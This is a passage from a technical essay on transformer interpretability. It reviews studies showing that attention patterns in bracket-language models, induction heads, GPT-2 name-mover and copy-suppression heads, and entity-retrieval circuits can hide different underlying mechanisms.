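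They also prove an approximate version for strings of a fixed length $N$. In a nearly optimal model, a matched pair's contribution, relative to that of a reference prefix with few matched pairs, is at most a constant divided by $N$. But the condition for being "nearly optimal" is extremely strict. With two bracket types, a maximum depth of 4 and equal chances of opening and closing, the shortest strings covered have 33 brackets, and the loss must be below roughly $2 \times 10^{-40}$. No ordinary training run could be expected to reach that loss, so whether trained models are balanced has to be tested experimentally.

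### What training finds

Wen and colleagues mainly used models with two layers and one head per layer, trained on strings of fewer than 28 brackets with two bracket types and a maximum depth of 4. They tested whether the models could predict a closing bracket from the text before it. All the models were at least 97% accurate on strings like those in training. Most of their second-layer attention patterns were not stack-like, and they changed with the random initialization, the learning rate and how the model encoded positions.

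To measure how much the patterns differed, Wen and colleagues trained 40 models per architecture from different random initializations. For each pair of models, they summed the squared differences between attention weights on one test prefix:

| Second-layer patterns compared | Average variation |
|---|---|
| Standard models with position encoding | 2.20 |
| Standard models without position encoding | 2.27 |
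| Models with a minimal first layer | 0.24 |
| Randomly generated patterns | 2.85 |

The standard models differed from each other nearly as much as random patterns do, but their patterns were not necessarily random. Random patterns have fairly even rows, so two of them are never very far apart, whereas two heads that put all their weight on different tokens differ by 2 in every row. When Wen and colleagues used incomplete strings instead of complete ones, the variation among models without position encoding rose to 14.51. Some of these models attended mostly to the current token and others to the first.

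Wen and colleagues suggest that the minimal first layer reduces variation between models because it constrains what they can learn. But agreement between the models isn't evidence that they use a stack, because most of their attention patterns were still not stack-like, and the patterns changed when the researchers encoded type and depth differently.

None of this rules out the defence that stack-like models do better on long strings. Wen and colleagues tested models with a minimal first layer on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, around 16 times the training length. Accuracy was far lower than on short strings, and models that violated the balance condition more tended to do worse. They then added a training penalty for any difference between the model's logits on a string and its logits on the same string with a few nested pairs of brackets placed before it. This reduced violations and improved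 accuracy on long strings.

So models can get better at long strings by becoming more balanced, without any pressure towards a stack-like pattern. But balance itself may not cause the improvement, since the penalty directly teaches the model to ignore matched pairs, and handling long strings largely requires this. When models were trained on incomplete strings, balance no longer correlated with accuracy, but the penalty still helped.

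### Tidy patterns on a copying task

The models discussed so far carry out a structured computation that their attention patterns don't reveal. Wen and colleagues describe the reverse case in an appendix, where the attention pattern suggests a computation that the task doesn't need. They again trained transformers on bracket strings, but the correct output at each position was the input token itself. A model can do this without moving information between positions, because the residual stream at each position already contains the token.

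One four-layer model reached over 96% validation accuracy, and its attention patterns looked easy to interpret. The second layer attended to one kind of bracket, the third to closing brackets, and the fourth avoided one kind. A researcher who didn't know the task might conclude that the model was sorting brackets by type or tracking which ones had closed. In a one-layer model with over 90% accuracy, the head attended only to closing brackets, which doesn't help it copy an open one. In another four-layer model, some heads attended to the current token, which fits the task, while others attended to closing brackets.

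These examples are more troubling for the usual inference than the even patterns are, because a tidy pattern may lead a researcher to a wrong explanation, while with an even one the researcher can at least see that an explanation is missing. Wen and colleagues present the examples as preliminary, and they don't show that the tidy heads have no effect at all. Ablating each head would test whether it has one.

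Wen and colleagues discuss two 2019 studies with conflicting evidence on whether heads with interpretable patterns matter more in language models. Kovaleva and colleagues switched off one head at a time and found that the most important head in a layer usually had no interpretable pattern. Voita and colleagues instead removed heads gradually while the rest of the model adapted, and most of the remaining heads had recognisable functions. Wen and colleagues suspect the results differ because the studies measured importance differently. A head may be essential to a model as trained but easy to replace if the other heads can adjust.

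### From single components to whole circuits

Inspecting a single weight matrix has a similar problem. Wen and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large random transformer very probably contains a close approximation of any given smaller one, which one can uncover by pruning (setting some of the weights to zero). The approximation needs only some of the large network's layers. The others can be anywhere in the network and just pass their input along. So for any weight matrix, there are two pruned networks that share it exactly but compute different functions. The proof doesn't show that training produces such pairs.

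Wen and colleagues limit their conclusion to "myopic" methods, which examine one component at a time. They say their results don't contradict mechanistic interpretability work that analyses how the parts of a particular model function together. They also accept that interpretable attention patterns can emerge, and that predicting which solution a model will learn requires studying the training process.

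Later work has analysed whole trained models. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated small transformers into programs and removed every part that didn't affect the output. They counted a translation as successful if the program matched the model's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. For a model trained on one bracket type with a maximum depth of 4, the shortest program attended evenly to all tokens and compared the proportions of open brackets, closing brackets and start symbols. It allowed a closing bracket when open brackets outnumbered closing ones, and the end of the string when the two were equal.

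This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce counting with even attention. At maximum depths of 2 and 12, the extracted programs gave open and closing brackets different weights and corrected for this later, much as the balance condition allows. But these languages have only one bracket type, so recognizing them doesn't require a stack.

The word "stack" can also mislead in such experiments. Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, trained a probe to read what he calls stack depth, then removed the main direction the probe used. The share of strings the model got entirely right fell to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect. However, his strings interleave several one-type Dyck strings, which a model can handle with one counter per type. Stacks and counters both track depth, so the result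 is consistent with either. Singh also removed the direction only from the final vectors, just before the output, so the experiment doesn't show how the model computed the depth.

The clearest evidence for the stack-like solution comes from Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. From a closing bracket, the second-layer head of their largest models put 98% to 99.7% of its attention on the last unmatched open bracket, consistently across random seeds. On harder versions of the task, blocking attention to that bracket reduced accuracy by 0.967 for pairs at least ten positions apart, compared with 0.014 for blocking attention to a random token.

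The first intervention would not have ruled out a tally. In the "([]" example, if the head can't attend to "(", only the start token and a pair that cancels remain, so a tallying model fails too. The second intervention is more informative because, in a tallying model, blocking one bracket of a matched pair leaves its partner uncancelled, which can cause errors if the pair is at the depth that the MLP reads. A head that puts at least 98% of its weight on one token also has little weight left for tallying the others, unless their value vectors are very long.

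These models may have become stack-like, when those of Wen and colleagues mostly didn't, because they lacked room for a tally. The tally in Wen and colleagues' proof needs a separate direction for every combination of bracket type and depth. Their own experiments needed only 8 directions, which fit easily into a residual stream with 50 dimensions. Sharma and colleagues' language would need 200, and their models had at most 64 dimensions. A head that retrieves one bracket only has to pass on which of the 20 types it is. This explanation is a conjecture, and the models also differed in other ways, including how they encoded positions.

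Sharma and colleagues found that probes could read depth from the residual stream, but removing the directions the probes used had little effect on predictions. Interventions on queries and keys nevertheless suggested that depth helps determine where the second layer attends. This would fit Yao and colleagues' construction, in which the model uses depth to find the right bracket and then bases its output on that bracket.

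The algorithms in models trained on ordinary text are harder to identify. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) reports a circuit for nested brackets in one such model, but leaves open whether it resembles any of the algorithms constructed by hand. Sharma and colleagues studied a simpler language task, training four models to match a verb to its subject in template sentences with distracting nouns in between. All four were more than 99% accurate. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three but not the fourth, which suggests that even this small task has more than one learnable solution.

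## Heads that look at the same token for different reasons

Models trained on the same bracket task often attended to different tokens. Heads can also attend to the same token for different reasons, because their query-key parts respond to different properties that the token happens to have. Their attention patterns then match only when those properties occur together.

### Three rules for one string

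Suppose a head reads the string A B C A and, at the last A, puts nearly all its weight on B. At least three rules would have this result:

- The match rule attends to the token that followed the earlier A.
- The offset rule attends to the token two positions back.
- The token rule attends to B, wherever B is.

Two more strings tell them apart. The table gives the token that each rule picks from the last A:

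| String | Match | Offset | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B C A | B | B | B |
| A B C D A | B | C | B |
| A C B A | C | C | B |

In A B C D A, the extra token makes the offset rule pick C, while the other two rules still pick B. Swapping B and C in A B C A gives A C B A, where the token rule picks B and the other two pick C. Together, these two strings distinguish all three rules. A C D B A alone also distinguishes them, since the match rule picks C, the offset rule D and the token rule B.

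A set of test strings separates a list of rules if, for every pair of rules, at least one string makes them pick different tokens. The researcher therefore has to list the rival rules before choosing the strings, and the strings may not separate a rule that isn't on the list from those that are. For example, a head that always attends to the second token of the text would pick B, B and C in the table, exactly as the match rule does. Separating the two takes a string like D A B C A, where the match rule picks B and the second-token rule picks A.

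The usual test for induction heads, a random sequence that repeats, has a similar problem. If the sequence has $n$ tokens, the token after the earlier match is always $n-1$ positions back, so a head with a fixed offset can pass the test unless $n$ varies. A B C A is the start of such a test with $n=3$, which is why the match and offset rules lead to the same token.

The alternatives on the list may not be equally likely. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend one position back but not heads that attend two back, perhaps because two heads that each attend one back can together have the same effect. So the offset rule may deserve low prior odds here, though it is easy to test.

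A head may also follow several rules at once. Suppose a head adds 3 to a token's score for each rule the token satisfies. In A B C A, B satisfies three rules, so it scores 9 and gets over 99% of the weight. In A C D B A, the tokens C, D and B satisfy one rule each, so each scores 3 and gets about a third of the weight. A researcher who saw only the first string could think the head strongly follows whichever one of the three rules they were testing for.

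### Two routes to an induction pattern

Even a head that passes every test for the match rule can implement the rule in more than one way. In the first algorithm, an earlier head records at B that the previous token was A, which changes the induction head's key at B. In the second, an earlier head copies the position of the first A to the last A, which changes the induction head's query at the last A so that it matches the position after the first A.

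Elhage and colleagues mention the second algorithm, pointer arithmetic, in a footnote as an option for models that keep position information in the residual stream. A researcher can therefore sometimes rule it out from the architecture alone. For example, rotary position encoding adds nothing to the residual stream, so the earlier head has no position vector to copy. When a model could learn either algorithm, pointer arithmetic seems to form less easily in training.

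Weights can also provide evidence. In a two-layer attention-only model, Elhage and colleagues measured how strongly the query, key and value weights of each second-layer head read from the output of each first-layer head. They multiplied the relevant matrices, divided the size of the product by the sizes of its factors, and subtracted what random matrices would give. Only the keys showed a significant connection, and only to one first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token. This is what the first algorithm requires. (They have since published a corrected diagram of these measurements, because a bug had affected the original.)

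That evidence shows where the main connection is, but other paths may matter too. In another small model, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested a mechanism much like the first algorithm and found that it explained only 35% of the loss. A somewhat more general hypothesis explained 89%. The induction heads also used information from various paths besides previous-token heads and the original token vectors.

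The two routes could also behave differently when the current token has several earlier occurrences. Say A has occurred twice, once before B and once before C. In the first algorithm, the keys at B and C both match in full. In the second, the earlier head divides its weight between the two As and brings back an average of their positions, so B and C each get half a match. Let a full match score 8, and let 100 other tokens score 0:

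| Earlier occurrences of A | Weight on the successors, shifted keys | Weight on the successors, pointer arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| One | 97% | 97% |
| Two | 98% | 52% |

This calculation leaves out normalisation and assumes that the vectors for different positions don't overlap, so real heads would differ less cleanly. It still suggests that repeated tokens are a better test than a single match.

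Experiments in which the current token has several earlier matches have found further differences between induction heads. The blog post *'Recency bias' in an induction head* describes a head in a two-layer model that slightly favours later matches, apparently without relying on position embeddings. Saanum (2025) found that some induction heads are also sensitive to the tokens before the earlier match. In D A B … E A C … D A, such a head could favour B over C because D also precedes the first A, whereas matching only the current token would not by itself produce this preference. In A B C D A, where the final A has only one earlier match, all these heads would attend to B.

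### Position and content

The offset and token rules are extreme cases, one using only position and the other only content. Many heads use both. The first layer of GPT-2 shows how the two combine, because GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token vector before the first layer. Let $e_j$ be the token vector at position $j$ and $p_j$ the position vector. For a current token with query $q$, the score is

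$$s_{ij} = \frac{q\cdot W_K e_j}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{q\cdot W_K p_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The softmax exponentiates this sum, which turns it into a product. If $f_j$ is the exponential of the first term and $g_j$ that of the second, then

$$A_{ij} = \frac{f_j\, g_j}{\sum_{l\le i} f_l\, g_l}$$

The content factor $f_j$ depends on which token is at $j$, and the positional factor $g_j$ depends on the token's position. The positional factors alone give the pattern the head would have if every token were the same. GPT-2 normalises each vector before it reaches the head, so the split is approximate. In GPT-2 small, the approximation is reasonable because the scaling varies only between about 0.15 and 0.175.

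Of the 12 first-layer heads in GPT-2 small, six have positional factors that decay over roughly 50 tokens. Three others attend mainly to the previous five tokens. Two attend almost entirely to copies of the current token, and one of these responds only to nearby copies, so its attention weight on a copy depends on both the token's identity and its distance. The role of the remaining head is unclear.

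The positional and content factors can cancel out, so that neither is visible in the attention pattern. Suppose three tokens have positional factors of 1, 2 and 4 and content factors of 4, 2 and 1. The products are all 4, so the row is even, although the positional factor strongly favors recent tokens and the content factor equally strongly favors the kind of token that comes first. Reversing the order of the tokens gives products of 1, 4 and 16, and the last token gets 76% of the weight. In later layers, the residual stream is not a simple sum of position and content, so the split into two factors may no longer hold.

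Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, asked which kind of attention a model should learn. Their model was simple enough to analyse mathematically: a single attention layer with the same weights for queries and keys, no trained value weights, and sentences of two random vectors. It had to imitate a target attention table

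$$(1-\omega)\,T_{\text{content}} + \omega\, T_{\text{position}}$$

where $T_{\text{content}}$ depends only on the tokens and $T_{\text{position}}$ is a fixed table. The training loss had two relevant minima. At one, the learned weights lined up with the position vectors, and at the other with the direction that determined $T_{\text{content}}$.

Which minimum was lower depended on $\alpha$, the number of training examples divided by the dimension of the token vectors. For a sizeable range of $\omega$, the positional solution had the lower loss until $\alpha$ passed a threshold $\alpha_c$, after which the content-based solution did. The threshold rose as the target became more positional. At $\omega = 0.3$, the positional solution was worse than a linear layer that could use only position, and attention outperformed that layer only once it had enough data to use content.

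In theory, two heads trained on different amounts of the same data could therefore end up with different mechanisms. But the analysis identifies the solution with the lowest loss, which training may not find. Cui and colleagues reached each minimum by starting training close to it, and they needed to know the target's weights to start near the content-based one. From random starting points, training could reach either minimum or get stuck in another.

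Cui and colleagues also trained a small transformer with an MLP layer to count. For each of the 15 tokens in a sequence, the transformer had to output how often that token occurred. For a shorter sequence such as A B B C, the correct output would be 1, 2, 2, 1. In one version, the attention scores could not depend on position, and in another they could not depend on content. Both versions reached a test accuracy close to 100%. When the researchers removed these restrictions and trained further, the weights barely changed, which suggests that each solution is stable.

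The content-based version attends from each token to its identical copies. The positional version has almost the same attention pattern for every input, strongest from each token to itself, and its MLP layer does the counting. A researcher could distinguish the two by looking at their patterns, but this would be harder if the input had no repeated tokens. Each token's only identical copy would then be itself, so both versions should attend most strongly along the diagonal.

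### Retrieving an entity from a list

The same ambiguity arises when large language models look up something in a list. For example, a model may be given a list of which person loves which food and then asked what Tim loves. Earlier studies with two or three pairs found that models retrieve the answer by position. They determine which pair Tim is in, such as the second, and retrieve the food from the pair at that position.

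*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested this against two alternatives. A lexical mechanism uses the name in the question, "Tim", to retrieve whatever goes with it. A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that the model picked up earlier, which points to the answer itself. On an ordinary text, all three mechanisms lead to the same food.

To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues paired each text with a second one in which the mechanisms' pointers would lead to different places:

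| | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Pair 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Pair 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Pair 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

They ran the model on the second text, took the residual stream vector at the last token, and inserted it into the run on the original text. If the vector points to the second pair, the model should answer "jam". If it contains the name "Ann", the model should answer "ale", and if it contains a pointer to "pie", the model should answer "pie". If the vector has no effect, the answer should remain "tea". As with A C D B A, each rule leads to a different result.

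Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks of this kind, and two of the models on ten tasks. With 20 groups of entities in the text, position almost entirely determined the answer when the vector pointed to the first or last group, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle of the list. Many of the other answers came from groups near the one the vector pointed to, as if the model represented position only roughly. This explains why the earlier studies could be right about their own texts, whose lists of two or three groups had little or no middle.

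In the middle groups, the other two mechanisms made up for the vague position, and how much each contributed depended on the word order within a group. The model relied mainly on the lexical mechanism to retrieve the last item in a group and on the reflexive one to retrieve the first. Attention only runs backwards, so in "Tim loves tea" the vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, and no key there can match "tea" when the question is who loves tea. But the vector at "tea" can contain a pointer to "Tim", and the "tea" in the question can fetch that pointer and pass it on.

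The transplanted vector might have produced "pie" because it already contained the answer. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that Ann loved cod, which the original text never mentions. The model did not answer "cod". This is the expected result if the vector held a pointer, because the original text had no cod for it to point to. The same transplant one layer later did make the model answer "cod", so the model was not limited to naming foods in the text.

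They then combined the mechanisms in a formula for the logit of each group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups to which the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point. The first term is a bell curve around $i_P$ whose width depends on the position, and the others each add to a single group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the weights to one model's answers under all 8,000 combinations of the three pointers, holding some combinations back for testing. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the formula's predictions scored 0.95 on average:

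| Version of the formula | First item | Middle item | Last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Blurred position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise the contrast with exact position, which averages 0.44 and does worse than guessing evenly among the groups (0.50). That comparison somewhat favours their account, because a prediction that puts all its probability on one group scores much lower whenever the model is a little uncertain. Blurred position alone scores between 0.69 and 0.84. The rows that leave out one mechanism are better evidence, since the score drops just where the word-order argument predicts.

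Gur-Arieh and colleagues also lengthened the text by putting filler sentences between the groups, which weakened the lexical mechanism and made the model rely more on position. With 10,000 tokens of filler, position information almost disappeared for every group in the first half of the list except the first.

These experiments replaced the whole vector at the last token, so they show which information guides retrieval but not how individual heads use it. One head's query might combine all three pointers, or different heads might each use one.

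### Splitting a score into pairs of features

To study a single head, one can take its scores apart. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe a method called QK attribution. It starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each residual stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features, and researchers label each one by looking at the texts in which it is active. The method then has three steps:

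1. Write the vectors at the current position $i$ and the attended position $j$ as sums of features, $x_i = \sum_a \alpha_a u_a + \varepsilon_i$ and $x_j = \sum_b \beta_b u_b + \varepsilon_j$. The numbers $\alpha_a$ and $\beta_b$ are the strengths of the features, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture.
2. Put both sums into the formula for the score and multiply out:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_a\sum_b \alpha_a\beta_b\; u_a^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, u_b + (\text{terms with } \varepsilon \text{ or a bias})$$

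3. Sort the terms by size. Each one belongs to a pair, with one feature on the query side and one on the key side.

Applied to A B C A, the method could give these results for three heads that all have a score of 6 for B (the numbers are invented):

| Query side, at the last A | Key side, at B | Match head | Offset head | Token head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current token is A | Previous token was A | 6 | 0 | 0 |
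| Position is 4 | Position is 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Bias | Current token is B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total score | | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The attribution separates heads that the pattern can't, without needing a second string.

Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to the connection between a feature at one position and a feature at another, to find which heads' scores are worth breaking down.

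In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku is given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", and it continues with "Sally". Although this looks like ordinary induction, the heads that attended from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" seemed to combine two broader rules, favouring names in general and names of aunts or uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle features from these heads' keys at "Sally", the model predicted generic aunt names instead. A text that also mentioned an Uncle Bob would be a useful further test, since a rule about relatives' names might give weight to "Bob" but a strict match on "Aunt" would not.

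In the earlier step, the heads that attended from "Sally" back to the first "Aunt" looked like previous-token heads, but their scores came mainly from a "first name" feature on the query side and a "title before a name" feature on the key side. The title is also the previous token in this sentence, so a rule based on titles and a rule based on distance produce the same attention weight. Kamath and colleagues expect position to play some part, because otherwise the head couldn't choose the right title in a text with several titled names.

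Several feature interactions can contribute to one attention score. When the text mentioned "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ended with "Aunt Mary", a "Mary" feature in the query interacted with a "token after Mary" feature in the key at "Sue". Features for the names of aunts or uncles also interacted with each other. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with an aunt's name, contributed little. So the heads were adding a literal match to a looser match by category, and either could have drawn attention to "Sue".

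In another example, different heads attend to the same word for opposite reasons. The model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow, and no when asked whether it is red. One group of heads attends strongly from "yellow" to "banana" in the first question, and another group attends strongly from "red" to "banana" in the second. The pair of yellow and banana features raises the first group's attention scores and lowers the second's, while the pair of red and banana features does the reverse. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out a banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

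The method explains scores, which are not yet attention weights. A pair that adds 5 to the score of every position has no effect on the pattern, even if its value in the list is large. Competition between positions causes a subtler problem. Suppose a head gives a score of 8 to one kind of token, 4 to another, and 0 to the ten remaining tokens. The second kind gets 85% of the weight when the first is absent but only 2% when it is present, yet the attribution for the second token is the same in both texts. Luger and colleagues raise this kind of priority rule as an open question, because their analyses, too, have looked at one pair of tokens at a time.

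Attribution to features also misses some effects of position. With rotary encoding, part of the score depends on the distance between two tokens and doesn't appear in any residual stream feature, so the offset head in the table would need a different analysis. The $\varepsilon$ terms can also be large, in which case the named features account for only part of the score. Finally, an attribution doesn't explain how the model computed the features themselves. In a multiple-choice example, heads attended to the correct option because of a "correct answer" feature there, but Kamath and colleagues couldn't fully trace how the model had computed that feature because of error terms.

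### Heads with several jobs

An attribution also applies to one pair of tokens in one text, and the same head may have other reasons elsewhere. Luger and colleagues examined an early-layer head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers already knew from its role in tracking line width. On a wider range of text, it did three things:

| Text | Attends from | Attends to |
|---|---|---|
| The year 1776, split into "1" and "776" | 776 | 1 |
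| A long word, split into "interpret" and "ability" | ability | interpret |
| Text with line breaks | A newline | An earlier newline |

A researcher might call this a previous-token head after seeing only the years and the split words, or a newline head after seeing only the line breaks. Most of the examples Luger and colleagues looked at fitted one of the three behaviours.

Luger and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to check whether the three behaviours also differ inside the head. The head's queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters for the three behaviours. They treat this as a way to generate hypotheses, since vectors can differ in directions that don't affect the scores. A stronger test would replace the head with three simpler ones and check that together they reproduce its output, but nobody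 has done this for this head.

Even within one behaviour, a few attributions can suggest too broad a rule. In the case of years, the attributions paired a "1" feature with a feature for the three remaining digits. This pairing seemed to cover every year that the tokenizer splits this way, from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried all the years in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had indicated.

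Conversely, behaviours that look unrelated can have a common cause. The head behind the multiple-choice example also responds to sentiment labels and to speakers in a dialogue. Its activations form one continuous cloud, and its query-key part brings together features that are nearly unrelated in the residual stream, such as different ways of marking content as relevant. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this head has one general function, finding the content the model is about to repeat, but they don't yet have a description precise enough to test.

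Another head attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd", as a head linking basketball teams to their players might, but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although Jason Kidd is better known as a Net. Luger and colleagues then wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, one of them wrongly. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended most to the foreign city, compared with 20% expected by chance. The head's query for a country pointed away from the keys of that country's own cities, with an average cosine similarity of −0.47, and was almost unrelated to the keys of other cities (0.01). In ordinary text, this preference for the mismatched city was much harder to recognise, and some of the head's strongest examples had nothing to do with places.

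## Heads that look at the same token but pass on different information

The heads in the previous section attended to a token for different reasons. Heads can also differ in what they do with the token, since a head's attention pattern doesn't determine its value-output part. In an invented example earlier, one head copied the token it attended to and another negated it. GPT-2 small has real heads of both kinds.

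### Name movers and negative name movers

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) calls this task indirect object identification. The correct answer is the recipient, whose name occurs once, rather than the giver, whose name occurs twice. Across 100,000 such sentences, the recipient's logit was higher than the giver's 99.3% of the time, with an average gap of 3.56.

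To find the heads that affect this gap directly, Wang and colleagues developed path patching, a version of activation patching that changes a head's output only along chosen routes. They replaced one head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a matching sentence that had three unrelated names, while every other head kept its original output. The replacement made the gap much smaller for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer). It made the gap larger for heads 10.7 and 11.10, so these two had been pushing the output away from the right answer.

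The first three heads put an average weight of 0.59 on the recipient's name. The more weight they put on a name, the more their output raised its logit, with a correlation above 0.81. Wang and colleagues called them name mover heads. They called the other two negative name movers because those heads have the same properties but lower the logit of the name they attend to.

Since the attention pattern doesn't show the direction of the effect, Wang and colleagues tested the value-output part separately. They took the residual stream vector at a name, multiplied it by the head's value-output map as if the head attended only to that name, and converted the result into logits. A head's copy score is the share of names for which the name itself is among the five highest logits. The name movers all scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they reversed the sign of the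 map, the negative name movers scored 98% and an average head 12%.

The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified for this task produced a gap of about 3.1 by themselves. Removing both negative heads raised it to 4.07, but removing just one raised it to 3.27 at most, because the other partly compensated. Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads help the model hedge, which would limit the loss when its prediction is wrong.

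### Copy suppression

Head 10.7 also lowers the logit of the right token on repeated random sequences, where there are no names or recipients. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied it on ordinary web text and proposed a general function that would explain both results. After "All's fair in love and", it would work as follows:

1. Earlier layers predict "love" again, because the word has already occurred.
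2. The head detects this prediction and attends back to "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes other words, such as "war", more probable.

To test the third step, McDougall and colleagues applied the head's value-output map to every token in the vocabulary. For 84.70% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell the most. In real text, the same was true in 78.24% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token.

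For the second step, McDougall and colleagues used the direction that raises a token's logit as the query and compared it with the keys of all tokens. The best match was the token itself for 95.72% of the vocabulary. However, GPT-2 uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to compute logits, so the head might just be matching identical tokens. When they used the representation of an input token as the query instead, the matches were much worse, which suggests that the head responds to predictions.

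They then removed everything from the head except copy suppression. On the output side, they kept only the part of each attended token's contribution that lowered that token's own logit. On the attention side, they kept only contributions from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. If $D_{\text{kept}}$ measures how far this changes the model's predictions, and $D_{\text{removed}}$ how far they change when an average replaces the whole head's direct effect, the share explained is

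$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}} = 76.9\%$$

Restricting only the head's attention preserved 95.2% of the effect, while restricting only its output preserved 81.1%, so most of what the account leaves out is in the head's output. The attention restriction is fairly lenient, though, because it keeps the head's actual weights on the selected tokens. A stricter version, which rebuilt the queries from the model's predictions, recovered less of the effect.

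If this account is right, name movers and negative name movers also differ in their query-key parts. Other heads reduce the name movers' attention to "John". The negative heads attend to "Mary" because the name movers have already raised its logit.

Copy suppression is another possible explanation for weight on B in the sequence A B … A. If earlier induction heads have already raised B's logit at the second A, a copy-suppression head will attend to B without comparing the two As. This could explain why some heads that Olsson and colleagues found in larger models score well on prefix matching but negatively on copying. In support, McDougall and colleagues found across several model families that heads that lowered the correct token's logit on repeated random sequences also tended to suppress names in the indirect object task. Head 10.7 ranked first among GPT-2 small's heads on both measures.

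Some evidence also supports the hedging idea. Removing the head's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. McDougall and colleagues caution that this may be a side effect, since the head could have formed simply to correct earlier layers that copy too much.

### Passing on a position instead of a word

The indirect object task also involves two induction heads. From the second "John", they attend to "went", the token after the first "John", and on repeated random sequences they pass both of Olsson and colleagues' tests. Later heads appear to use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John", although one would expect that output to promote "went" as the next word.

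Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the outputs of these heads and of some heads that attend directly to the first "John". Disrupting the later heads reduced the logit gap. Replacement outputs from sentences with the names in different positions produced at least 88% of that reduction, while outputs from sentences with other names in the same positions produced less than 8%. So in this task the heads mainly passed on a position, although Wang and colleagues didn't work out how the position gets into an induction head's output.

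The later heads attend from the end of the sentence to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and tell the name movers which name to avoid. They could do this by passing on the word "John", the position of the first "John", or both. Wang and colleagues varied the two separately, by replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, and measured the gap between the recipient's logit and the giver's:

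| Name information | Position information correct | Position information inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Both kinds of information matter. If $p$ is 1 for correct position information and −1 for inverted, and $n$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows, the gap is approximately

$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,n$$

with an average error of 7% of the original gap. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name. A researcher who saw only a weight of 0.51 on "John" would probably have guessed that the heads were passing on the name.

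### Attention that carries almost nothing

A head may also attend to a token and write hardly anything. As mentioned at the start, heads often put their weight on a default position with a small value vector when nothing matches the query. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of what each token actually contributes:

$$\lVert A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j \rVert = A_{ij}\,\lVert W_O W_V x_j \rVert$$

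(They also include the value bias, which this formula leaves out.) Here is an invented row from a head that attends mostly to a separator token:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of $W_O W_V x_j$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Noun | 0.15 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Comma | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

The noun contributes 7.5 times as much as the separator, with less than a fifth of the weight.

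Including $W_O$ matters because the relabelling of $W_V$ and $W_O$ described earlier can change the lengths of the value vectors without changing the head's output. Scaling attention weights by those lengths alone can therefore give different results for the same head. The relabelling doesn't change the product $W_O W_V x_j$.

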